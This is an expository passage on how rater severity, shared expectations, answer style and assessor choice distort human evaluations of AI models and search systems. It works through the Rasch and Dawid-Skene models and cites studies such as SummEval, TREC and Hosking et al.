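Without such a test, the best evidence against a shared drift comes from support tickets, which don't depend on the reviewers. Between May and September, candidates' tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews about doubled. This supports the view that the agent improved, but doesn't show by how much. The mix of candidates also changed, with referrals supplying 79 percent of applicants to jobs posted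 in April but only 44 percent in August. Referred candidates may have different calls from other candidates, or be more or less willing to complain.

### Different severity for different parts of the rubric

The gap of 0.79 is an average, and the gap varied widely depending on what was being scored. Reviewer B scored 1.40 standard deviations below Reviewer A on latency, but only 0.13 below on conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito explain that reviewers tend to differ where the rubric asks for a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and to agree where they only have to record an event, such as whether the video froze.

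A teaching experiment also supports this explanation, though only modestly. Strong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Should Teacher Observation Systems be Used for Making High-Stakes Decisions?*, randomly assigned experienced raters to one of three systems for scoring videos of lessons. The system that required the least interpretation, in which raters counted particular behaviours, did best on a set of criteria that included agreement between raters. But that system also differed from the others in how it kept raters' standards aligned, and two of the researchers had developed it.

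Because severity varies so much across the rubric, one correction per reviewer isn't enough. Suppose the firm measured each part in its own standard deviations and added 0.79 to all of Reviewer B's scores. Reviewer B's latency scores would still be 0.61 too low, and the structure scores would now be 0.66 too high. If Reviewer B scored half of each batch, the agent would seem about 0.3 worse on latency and 0.3 better on structure than it was. Engineers could then spend weeks speeding up an agent whose real problem was how it organised its questions. Zhang and Esposito therefore estimate a separate reviewer effect for each part.

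The most trustworthy improvement in their separate results is in conversation structure, where the share of interviews with a fault fell from 63 to 23 percent. This was the only one of the nine trends to pass their strictest correction for testing nine things at once. The reviewers hardly differed on structure, so this result depends much less on the adjustment for severity than the overall index does.

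## Summary ratings adjusted for each rater's severity

Zhang and Esposito corrected for a severe reviewer by adding a fixed amount to that reviewer's scores. On a short scale, no fixed amount is right for every output, because a severe rater and a lenient one may differ by a point on a mediocre summary but both give an excellent summary the top score. Exam boards have the same problem with their markers, and some use item response models, which estimate the hidden quality of a piece of work by modeling the probability of each score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply one of these models to ratings of AI-written news summaries.

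In OpenAI's data, fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, from human writers, and from a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. The 11-billion-parameter T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After adjusting for each rater's severity, two smaller models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers.

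### How the model separates quality from severity

The many-facet Rasch model compares the probability of each score with the probability of the score just below it:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold of step k

The unit is the logit, and one extra logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. Criterion difficulty allows for the possibility that high scores are harder to get for coverage than for coherence. The thresholds allow for some steps up the scale being harder than others.

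On a three-point scale with thresholds of −1 and 1 and a criterion difficulty of 0, a rater with a severity of 0.5 gives a summary with a quality of 1 an average rating of 2.21, and a rater with a severity of −0.5 gives it 2.57. If the summary's quality is 4, the same two raters average 2.92 and 2.97. The difference between them shrinks from 0.36 to 0.05, as it should near the top of the scale.

In an invented example of how the fit works, two raters mark summaries from systems A and B as acceptable or not, and the more severe rater happens to get most of A's summaries.

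| | Severe rater accepts | Lenient rater accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 58 of 100 |
| System B | 5 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 65 of 100 |

B has the better total. With one criterion and one step between the two answers, the difficulty and the threshold can both be set to zero, which leaves only quality and severity.

1. Turn each cell into odds. For A, the odds of acceptance are 40 to 40, or 1, with the severe rater and 18 to 2, or 9, with the lenient one. For B they are 1/3 and 3.
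2. Compare the raters on the same system. The lenient rater's odds are nine times as high for both systems, so the raters differ by log 9, or 2.20 logits.
3. Compare the systems under the same rater. A's odds are three times B's with both raters, so A is better by log 3, or 1.10 logits.
4. Choose a zero point, since the data determine only differences. If the raters' average severity is 0, their severities are 1.10 and −1.10, A's quality is 1.10 and B's is 0.

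A rater of average severity would accept 75 percent of A's summaries and 50 percent of B's. Real ratings never fit this neatly, so software searches for the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

As at micro1, the 40 ratings in which the raters crossed over provide the overlap this correction needs. Without any overlap, the standard software, Winsteps, reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions, according to its help page *Subset connectedness*. If the evaluator assigned the summaries at random, *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* suggests assuming that each group of raters saw equally good work on average.

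*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) applies the model to a professional exam in which 15 judges scored 287 candidates on 15 tasks each, from 0 to 3. Three judges divided each candidate's tasks among themselves, with one judge per task, and the combinations of judges varied so that all the judges were linked. Although the judges had trained thoroughly, their severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. After adjustment for severity, a candidate with 25 points out of 45 had nearly the same rating as one with 33 (0.43 and 0.41 logits). A pass mark of 30 raw points would have failed the first and passed the second because of who judged them. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that correcting scores in this way is fairer and more manageable than trying to eliminate the differences through training.

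### Why the summarization ranking changed

Three of OpenAI's raters were severe with most of the models, and three others were lenient. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because they also report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater's general severity should have lowered every model's average by about the same amount.

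Some of the reordering also appeared before any correction for raters. The larger of the two winning models, with 6.7 billion parameters, ranked third among the AI models by raw average but second under a simpler item response model with no rater terms. This may be because item response models stretch the top end of the scale, where most of the scores were.

The rest of the change depends on how Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model. They fitted it separately to each of the 19 sources, because a version with a term for the source could not be estimated. Each rater therefore has 19 severities, which varied noticeably from source to source. If a rater dislikes one source's style, a separate fit can treat that dislike as severity and remove it from the source's score. Each fit also has its own zero point, which makes averages from different fits hard to compare. With 6,312 ratings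 in all, each rater scored an average of only about 22 summaries per source, which is little data for estimating a severity and six thresholds.

A safer analysis would fit all the summaries together, with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated quality of each model's summaries. It wouldn't need a term for the source, because each summary comes from only one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that the choice of analysis can change the winner, but not that the adjusted ranking is correct.

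### Centrality and inconsistency

Their version of the model also gives each rater personal thresholds to capture centrality, the habit of scoring near the middle of the scale. Suppose a summary has a quality of 1 and the rater has a severity of 0. With thresholds of −1 and 1 on a three-point scale, the rater gives it the middle score 47 percent of the time. With thresholds of −3 and 3, this rises to 87 percent. Such a rater separates good work from bad less sharply, even if their severity is average. Rater 10 in the OpenAI data was severe and also tended to score near the middle, and was among the raters who had scored the model that ranked first after the adjustment.

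Analysts measure a rater's inconsistency by comparing the rater's actual scores with the scores the model predicts. They square the differences, scale them by the variation the model predicts, and average them for each rater. A result near 1 is normal, and a much higher one indicates an erratic rater. The results for the 15 exam judges ranged from 0.78 to 1.33.

The standard model flags erratic raters but still gives their scores the same weight as everyone else's, because it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes generalized models that relax this assumption. In effect, they multiply the right-hand side of the equation by a separate number for each rater, so they treat an inconsistent rater's scores as depending less on quality and give them less weight in the estimate.

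### SummEval: eight raters and two standards

Correcting for severity does little good if some raters are judging something else. The *SummEval* dataset (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) shows how large this problem can be. It contains 1,600 summaries, produced by running 16 summarization systems on 100 news articles. Three experts, who had all written research on summarization, and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

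Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the experts' average scores and the crowd workers' average scores. One summary ended a sentence with the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, because it was repetitive but accurate. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. They tended to give similar scores on all four criteria, as if they were rating their general impression each time.

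In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet Rasch model to these ratings. The results looked sound on the usual checks. The gaps between actual and predicted scores were about as large as expected under the model, and the estimated qualities had a reliability of 0.86. They then compared these estimates with those from seven AI judges. The correlation was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the three experts.

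Both human analyses corrected for severity, so the correction did not remove whatever difference separated the crowd workers from the experts. The AI judges' ratings can't be treated as the correct answers, and the judges may share some of the experts' habits. But the jump is large, and neither the residuals nor the reliability showed any sign of it.

The expert scores also have a weakness, because the experts could see one another's scores when they rechecked their largest differences in a second round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after that round. The model treats each rater as an independent expert, according to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, so the second-round scores make its estimates look more certain than they are. The model also assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality,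 a requirement that the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) sets out for exams. The "camera" summary doesn't fit that assumption well because it is accurate but badly written.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

When raters choose categories instead of scores, a different model can estimate how often each rater is wrong and give the better ones more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed it for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, where nobody knew the patients' true answers. Here it is for raters who check summaries for factual errors:

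1. Give each summary a provisional label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these labels. Estimate how often the rater flags faulty summaries and how often the rater flags sound ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each summary is faulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that a summary is faulty is proportional to the share of faulty summaries overall, multiplied by the probability that each rater would answer as they did if it were faulty. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through a case with three raters in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. In terms of summaries, 20 percent are faulty, and the raters have these rates:

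| | Flags faulty summaries | Flags sound summaries | Answer on this summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Faulty |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Faulty |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Sound |

For "faulty", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. For "sound", it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The probability that the summary is faulty is therefore only 0.11, although two of the three raters flagged it. It is this low partly because only a fifth of summaries are faulty. If half were, the probability would be 0.34, and the best rater's verdict would still outweigh the other two.

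This model accounts for severity and skill together. A rater who flags too many summaries still provides evidence if they flag faulty ones more often than sound ones. If a rater flags 90 percent of faulty and sound summaries alike, their flag multiplies both products by 0.9 and doesn't change the result.

If a rater is equally accurate on both kinds of summary and is right with probability p, their vote has weight log(p / (1 − p)). In a test of spotting errors planted in summaries, reported in *LongEval* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers were right 62 percent of the time and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 percent of the time. These accuracies give weights of 0.49 and 2.20, so one freelancer outvotes four workers but not five.

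Suppose that three such freelancers and five such workers judge the same summary and make their mistakes independently. If all eight votes count equally and a coin settles ties, the group is right 91.4 percent of the time. The three freelancers alone would be right 97.2 percent of the time, and all eight raters with the proper weights would be right 97.3 percent of the time. Weighting stops the weaker raters from lowering the group's accuracy, but they add almost nothing to a panel that already has three good raters.

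### How many items each rater should judge

Estimating a rater's skill requires several answers from that rater on items that other people have also judged, which is a reason not to spread the work as thinly as possible. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) study this trade-off in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. In their design, K raters judge each item and each rater judges m randomly assigned items. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's then estimates each rater's reliability and weights the answers accordingly.

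The value of the crowd depends on

q = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is a rater's probability of being right. If 30 percent of raters are always right and the rest guess, average skill is 0.65 and q is 0.3. If everyone has a skill of 0.65, q is only 0.09. The unequal crowd is more useful, provided that the evaluator can find out who the good raters are.

For the least favourable crowd with a given q, Karger and colleagues prove that the number of ratings needed per item grows in proportion to 1/q with their method and 1/q² with majority voting. If q halves, their method needs twice as many ratings and majority voting needs four times as many. Their method has an advantage only if

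(K − 1)(m − 1)q² > 1

When q is 0.3, five ratings per item and five items per rater are enough, since 4 × 4 × 0.09 is 1.44. If either K or m is 1, the left side is zero and nothing can be learned about anyone's skill. Collecting one rating per item, each from a different person, is therefore best for averaging but provides no information for weighting the raters. Weighting achieves most of its benefit once each rater judges only slightly more than 1/q items, or about five when q is 0.3.

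Karger and colleagues also tested the method on 28 Mechanical Turk workers, who each made 50 comparisons, judging which of two colours was closer to a third. The estimated q was 0.175. In theory, weighting should have overtaken majority voting at about five ratings per item, but it did so at about eight.

The formulas are better for comparing methods than for setting a budget. With a q of 0.3 and a target of 5 percent wrong labels, the proofs show that almost 400 ratings per item are always enough, and that fewer than about four are too few for the worst crowd. The proofs also assume that all items are equally hard and that the evaluator can't rehire the best workers. A company with regular raters can rehire its best ones, so it could do considerably better.

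The best way to assign items also depends on the goal. Karger and colleagues want the right label for every item, while a company ranking two systems needs only the right averages, and one rating on each of many items usually works better for that. Giving all raters a shared control task like the one at WMT, and spreading the remaining items thinly among them, would give the company most of the advantages of both shared items and wide coverage.

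### Too few ratings, and mistakes in the majority

Severity estimates are also less reliable when judges rate few items. The exam judges gave 287 ratings each on average, and the average standard error of their severities was 0.09 logits. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a judge with only five ratings would have a standard error of about 0.7. The severities had a standard deviation of only 0.24, so subtracting such rough estimates would add far more error than it removed. Each judge would need about 50 ratings for the error to fall to the size of the real differences between judges.

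Analysts can protect against this by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. With five ratings per rater, they would keep only about a tenth of each estimated severity, so the correction would do very little. It helps most when a few raters do most of the rating, and has little left to correct when thousands of raters each rate a handful of items.

Weighting raters by skill can't fix a mistake that most of them share. Suppose five raters check 100 summaries, of which 10 have obvious errors, 30 have subtle errors and 60 are sound. All five catch the obvious errors, but only one catches the subtle ones, so majority voting labels 90 summaries sound. The Dawid and Skene model starts from those labels and estimates that four raters are perfect and that the careful one raises false alarms on 30 of the 90. It then gives the careful rater less influence and produces the same wrong labels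 with high confidence.

Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the model cannot separate truth from falsehood if too many raters are systematically wrong. Karger and colleagues have to assume that raters are right more often than wrong on average. They suggest justifying this by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd believes. That definition satisfies the assumption but doesn't help someone checking for factual errors.

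In SummEval, the crowd workers outnumbered the experts five to three and agreed with one another more than the experts did in the first round (alpha of 0.49 versus 0.41). A method that infers skill from agreement could easily have favored the crowd's ratings over the experts'.

### People and AI models on one scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use the many-facet Rasch model in *Rating the Raters* to compare AI raters with people. The items are social media comments, and the raters answer ten questions about how hateful each comment is. Earlier ratings of 50,070 comments by 11,143 people had given each comment a score and each question a difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol kept these values fixed and estimated the severity of nine AI models from the models' ratings of 70 comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings.

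Severity here means reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation of 0.52).

A single correction per model would not bring the AI ratings into line with the human ones. Given their overall severity, all nine models were too ready to call a comment hate speech, yet most were too reluctant to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half. Although the models agreed well about violence, with an alpha of 0.76, they did not use that question's five answer options as an orderly scale from mild to severe.

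Severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly from the prediction. Sachdeva and others had earlier found that people also rate comments differently when the comments target their own group.

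A model with only one severity per rater treats part of such a pattern as general strictness and the rest as noise. Even general strictness may be a considered view of what counts as hateful. Subtracting it treats the average rater's standard as correct, which is reasonable if raters are only reading the same scale differently, but much harder to defend if they disagree about what is acceptable.

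An analyst can test for this by adding a term for each combination of rater and target group, or of rater and system, as Sachdeva and Boudol did. But estimating each term takes many ratings from one rater on one group or system. The AI models could each supply thousands of ratings, while a person who judges five items can't supply enough to estimate even one term.

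## Ratings that follow expectations: an error raters share

Severity corrections compare raters with one another, so they can't detect an error that all the raters make. Hearing about a product beforehand can cause such an error, because all its raters may have read the same announcement. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect by giving people the same AI models under different descriptions.

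### The same models with different descriptions

The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Before starting, each participant saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw a page for the model they were about to use, a third saw one for a stronger model from the same family (oversold), and the rest saw one for a weaker model (undersold). Someone could therefore use GPT-3.5 believing it was GPT-5.

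The participants did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases for sets of letters such as CRTW. They rated the model before and after using it. The table shows the average ratings from before.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
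| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap narrowed without closing, but they report no significance test of the remaining gap. Ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth, but that would also happen if using the AI removed the effect completely, so it isn't evidence that the effect lasts.

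The study is therefore good evidence that a description shapes first impressions, but weaker evidence that it still shapes ratings after people have used the model. Any gap that remained probably understates the effect, because the oversold group had weaker models on average (the best model in a family can't be oversold). *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader claim. In two experiments with a total sample of 1,260, higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality.

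### How good the work was

GPT-5 scored the participants' finished work from 1 to 5. Each step up in the model's real strength raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006), while each step up in its described strength raised it by 0.14, which could be chance (p = 0.276). The standard error of the second figure is about 0.13, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit of almost 0.4 from the description.

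The quality of a participant's work did not predict how their impression of the model changed. A rise of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a change of −0.01 standard deviations in usefulness and 0.11 in intelligence, neither significant. Whether the model had met the participant's expectations was a much better predictor (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence). This is not very surprising, because whether expectations were met and how impressions changed are both the same person's opinion of the same session.

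The finding of a weak link with quality depends on GPT-5's scores being accurate. To check them, three members of the researchers' lab scored 54 submissions for each task without knowing the model or the description. The average correlation between pairs of these raters was 0.298, and the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the raters' average was 0.301. Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

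That comparison favors GPT-5, because the average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, a fourth rater of the same kind should correlate at r / √((1 + 2r) / 3) with the average of the other three.

| Task | Two human raters | Expected for a fourth human against the average | GPT-5 against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
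| Job message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

GPT-5 did better than a fourth person would on the pictures, but less than half as well as a fourth person would on the other two tasks, where scores differed significantly between strong and weak models. It also scored work that participants had produced with GPT-5 itself. Noisy scores weaken correlations, so quality may well matter more to people's impressions than these results suggest.

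### A hundred raters with the same tilt

Raters in the experiment saw randomly assigned descriptions, so the descriptions created differences between raters. When a company launches a product, everyone may see the same flattering page, and its effect becomes a bias that all raters share.

Suppose that a chatbot should get an average rating of 5.0 for intelligence on the scale from 1 to 7, and that its launch page adds 0.3 points to everyone's rating, a little under half the gap between the oversold and undersold groups before use. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, about the same as in the study.

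| Raters | Average they would typically give | 95 percent confidence interval | Chance that the interval includes 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 4.68 to 5.92 | 84 percent |
| 100 | 5.3 | 5.10 to 5.50 | 15 percent |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 5.24 to 5.36 | Almost none |

Increasing the number of raters from ten to a hundred narrows the confidence interval so much that it usually excludes the true value, which the wider interval usually included. The remaining error is the floor from correlated errors described earlier, and here it points the same way on every item. Measures of agreement wouldn't reveal it. The bias cancels when a system is compared with one whose reputation is equally good, but not when the other system is unknown.

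### Attitudes to AI and who gets recruited

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows how a difference between individual raters could become a bias of the whole pool. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures presented as an AI's extractions from tables of company greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

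A week earlier, 1,230 of these people had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes left more errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics rejected correct figures more often, but the extra errors they caught outweighed this. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

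Spreading items across a mixed pool of raters reduces the influence of any one AI enthusiast, but the mix depends on recruitment. The survey sample matched the US adult population on age, sex and ethnicity, but too few of its members returned for the main task. Beck and colleagues filled the remaining places, more than half of the total, with ordinary Prolific recruits, who missed about as many errors as the more AI-friendly survey participants did. This hints that the usual way of hiring raters may favour people who trust AI too much, though the recruits' own attitudes to AI are unknown.

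Suppose enthusiasts miss 40 percent of errors and sceptics miss 20 percent. A large pool with equal numbers of each misses 30 percent, and one with nine enthusiasts to every sceptic misses 38 percent. If everyone is an enthusiast, the pool misses 40 percent, but a check on rater differences would not reveal the problem because the raters all have the same attitude.

The task can also push all raters in one direction. When Beck and colleagues required people to correct each figure they rejected, people rejected fewer figures. Everyone in an evaluation normally uses the same form, so adding raters would not correct this bias.

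### Confident answers and long answers

The way an answer is written can also mislead most raters in the same direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out the models' refusals.

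| Style of answer | Crowd workers marked an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 percent | 12.5 percent |
| No instruction about style | 4.3 percent | 20.3 percent |
| Assertive | 2.2 percent | 24.6 percent |

The crowd workers ranked the styles in the reverse order. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 12.5 to 24.6 percent could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is far too large to be. This may be partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

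The models in that study are old, but more recent work suggests that people still respond to signs of confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers that carried an indicator of high or low confidence. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers had the same two averages, respectively, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did. An indicator isn't quite the same as a confident tone, but it probably has a similar effect.

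The evidence that people prefer longer answers is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred them until repetition became a problem. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 percent. The preference also varies by language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), it was strongest in Hindi, where people favoured the longer answer in 85.6 percent of relevance judgments.

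Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. After adjustment for formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3 percent higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to about 52 percent. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were also associated with winning. These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

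The adjusted ranking wasn't clearly better. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on benchmarks, was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking. Adjusting for length and formatting can also remove real differences in quality, because longer answers may be more complete and better models may organise their answers better.

### Hiding the source

Hiding the source has better evidence behind it than any other remedy here, because researchers have randomly assigned labels to identical texts. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages, one by the writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with true labels and 61.5 percent when the labels were swapped. Queneau's name may explain some of the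 difference, since the follow-up tests tried more neutral labels only on AI judges, not on people.

A source label can also make raters worse at telling good work from bad. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Comments with a known fallacy averaged 2.40 with no source shown and 3.35 when labeled as human-written. Sound comments averaged about 3.84 whatever the label, so the human label shrank the gap between sound and faulty reasoning from about 1.4 points to 0.5. An AI label made little difference (faulty comments averaged 2.53), so these results matter most for evaluations that compare AI with human work.

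Hiding a model's name doesn't hide the tone or length of its answers. The French voters didn't know which models they were comparing, but style was still associated with winning. Regular users may also recognise a model from its writing, and customers rating a product they already use know what it is. Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring raters' expectations and adjusting for them in such cases, but they did not test whether this works.

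### Checking facts separately

Asking raters a separate question about accuracy is not enough to catch factual errors. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark factual errors separately from other faults and to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google, and the workers still missed most of the errors. Someone has to check the claims carefully, and often needs to know the subject. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared experts' verdicts with other participants' ratings of how confident they felt about the answers and how hard the advice would be to follow. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and those the experts considered flawed.

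Expert checking is expensive, but experts need to check only a random sample of outputs to estimate each system's error rate. The evaluator can then report accuracy alongside the preference scores, so that readers can see when a system has a pleasant style but a high error rate.

### Varying recruitment

Beck and colleagues recommend measuring raters' relevant attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group. This is sensible but untested, and it only moves the pool's average attitude towards the middle. In the example above, equal numbers of enthusiasts and sceptics still miss 30 percent of errors. Adding more raters doesn't solve this, just as it didn't solve the problem of low average skill in the translation contests.

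Using raters with varied chatbot experience may not do much to reduce the effect of expectations. In Morabito and colleagues' study, landing pages affected frequent chatbot users about as much as other people, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Paying raters for accuracy doesn't look promising either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus if they ranked among the most accurate tenth, and the offer made no meaningful difference.

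### Items with known answers

Items with known answers can reveal a shared bias because they measure raters against the truth instead of against each other. But the items have to contain the kind of mistake that raters tend to miss. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored these lower than the genuine answer more than 97 percent of the time. The raters were paying attention, but they still trusted mistakes that were stated confidently. In the emissions task, people caught 82 percent of figures with errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of figures that broke the reporting rules.

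With suitable items, an evaluator can also correct the result:

true error rate = (share of answers flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose raters flag 8 percent of a chatbot's answers as wrong. On the known items, they flag 30 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the right ones. The estimated error rate is then (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or about 21 percent. If the known wrong answers had contained obvious mistakes and the raters had caught 80 percent of them, the same formula would give about 8 percent, and the raters' figure would seem to need no correction.

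Evaluators also need a separate detection rate for each system. If raters catch fewer mistakes in confident answers, using one rate for all systems will make a confident chatbot look more accurate than it is. To compare it with a cautious chatbot, an evaluator should plant the same mistakes in confident and cautious answers and estimate how often raters catch them in each.

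## Replacing judges in search tests and removing votes from a chatbot leaderboard

Evaluators seldom have enough items with known answers, so they more often test a ranking by changing who judged what and checking whether the order stays the same. Search researchers have done this for decades and found that changing the judges usually doesn't change the ranking. On a chatbot leaderboard, however, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which chatbot ranked first. These findings are compatible because the tests were very different.

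### Three assessors for every search topic

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search systems on shared collections of documents. A topic describes what someone wants to find. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, and a person called an assessor decides which documents are relevant.

Average precision is one common score. At each relevant document in the list, the evaluator calculates the share of documents up to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares over all the relevant documents. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system lists them first and third, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If a stricter assessor accepts only the third document, the same list scores 0.33.

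Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether such differences change the ranking of systems. In the fourth TREC, three assessors had judged documents for each of 48 topics. NIST used 14 assessors in all, with unequal loads. The test worked like this:

1. For each topic, pick one of its three assessors.
2. Score and rank all the systems using only the chosen assessors' judgments.
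3. Repeat with other combinations and compare the rankings. There are 3⁴⁸ possible combinations, so the test can use only a sample.

The assessors often disagreed. The overlap between two assessors is the number of documents both call relevant, divided by the number at least one calls relevant. The original assessor's overlap with the other two was 0.42 and 0.49. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the documents chosen for a second opinion included too many relevant ones, and estimates overlaps of only 0.30 and 0.35 across all the documents.

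NIST found that the rankings still hardly changed, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938. The 33 systems make 528 pairs, so two rankings typically disagreed on only 16 of them. Absolute scores did change with the assessor, and Voorhees stresses in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that only the comparison between systems is meaningful.

The earlier arithmetic would predict this. An assessor's verdict on a document counts for every system that returned it, so the design is crossed and a strict assessor affects all the systems. Assessors' particular preferences partly average out over the 48 topics.

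The method also makes rankings look somewhat more stable than they would be with entirely new assessors, because two random combinations use the same assessor on about a third of the topics and each combination mixes the judgments of many people. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of search in Brazilian legal documents, recomputed the ranking from one person's judgments at a time. Most of the four people produced rankings close to the official one, but one person's judgments moved the third-placed system down to ninth.

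Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a collection from 2019. Its topics are short queries with no description, so assessors have to guess what the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined the searcher as the patient's sibling. Another imagined a medical reader who already knew the conditions, and rejected almost every document. Overlap on the collection's four grades of relevance was only 0.15, yet the new assessors' rankings of search systems had an average tau of 0.88 with the official ranking.

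Systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank the most. For example, a system that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a traditional keyword search ranked significantly lower under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, and the assessors reached 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best systems score 0.78 to 0.80, so this collection can no longer separate them reliably.

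### Less expert, lenient and careless assessors

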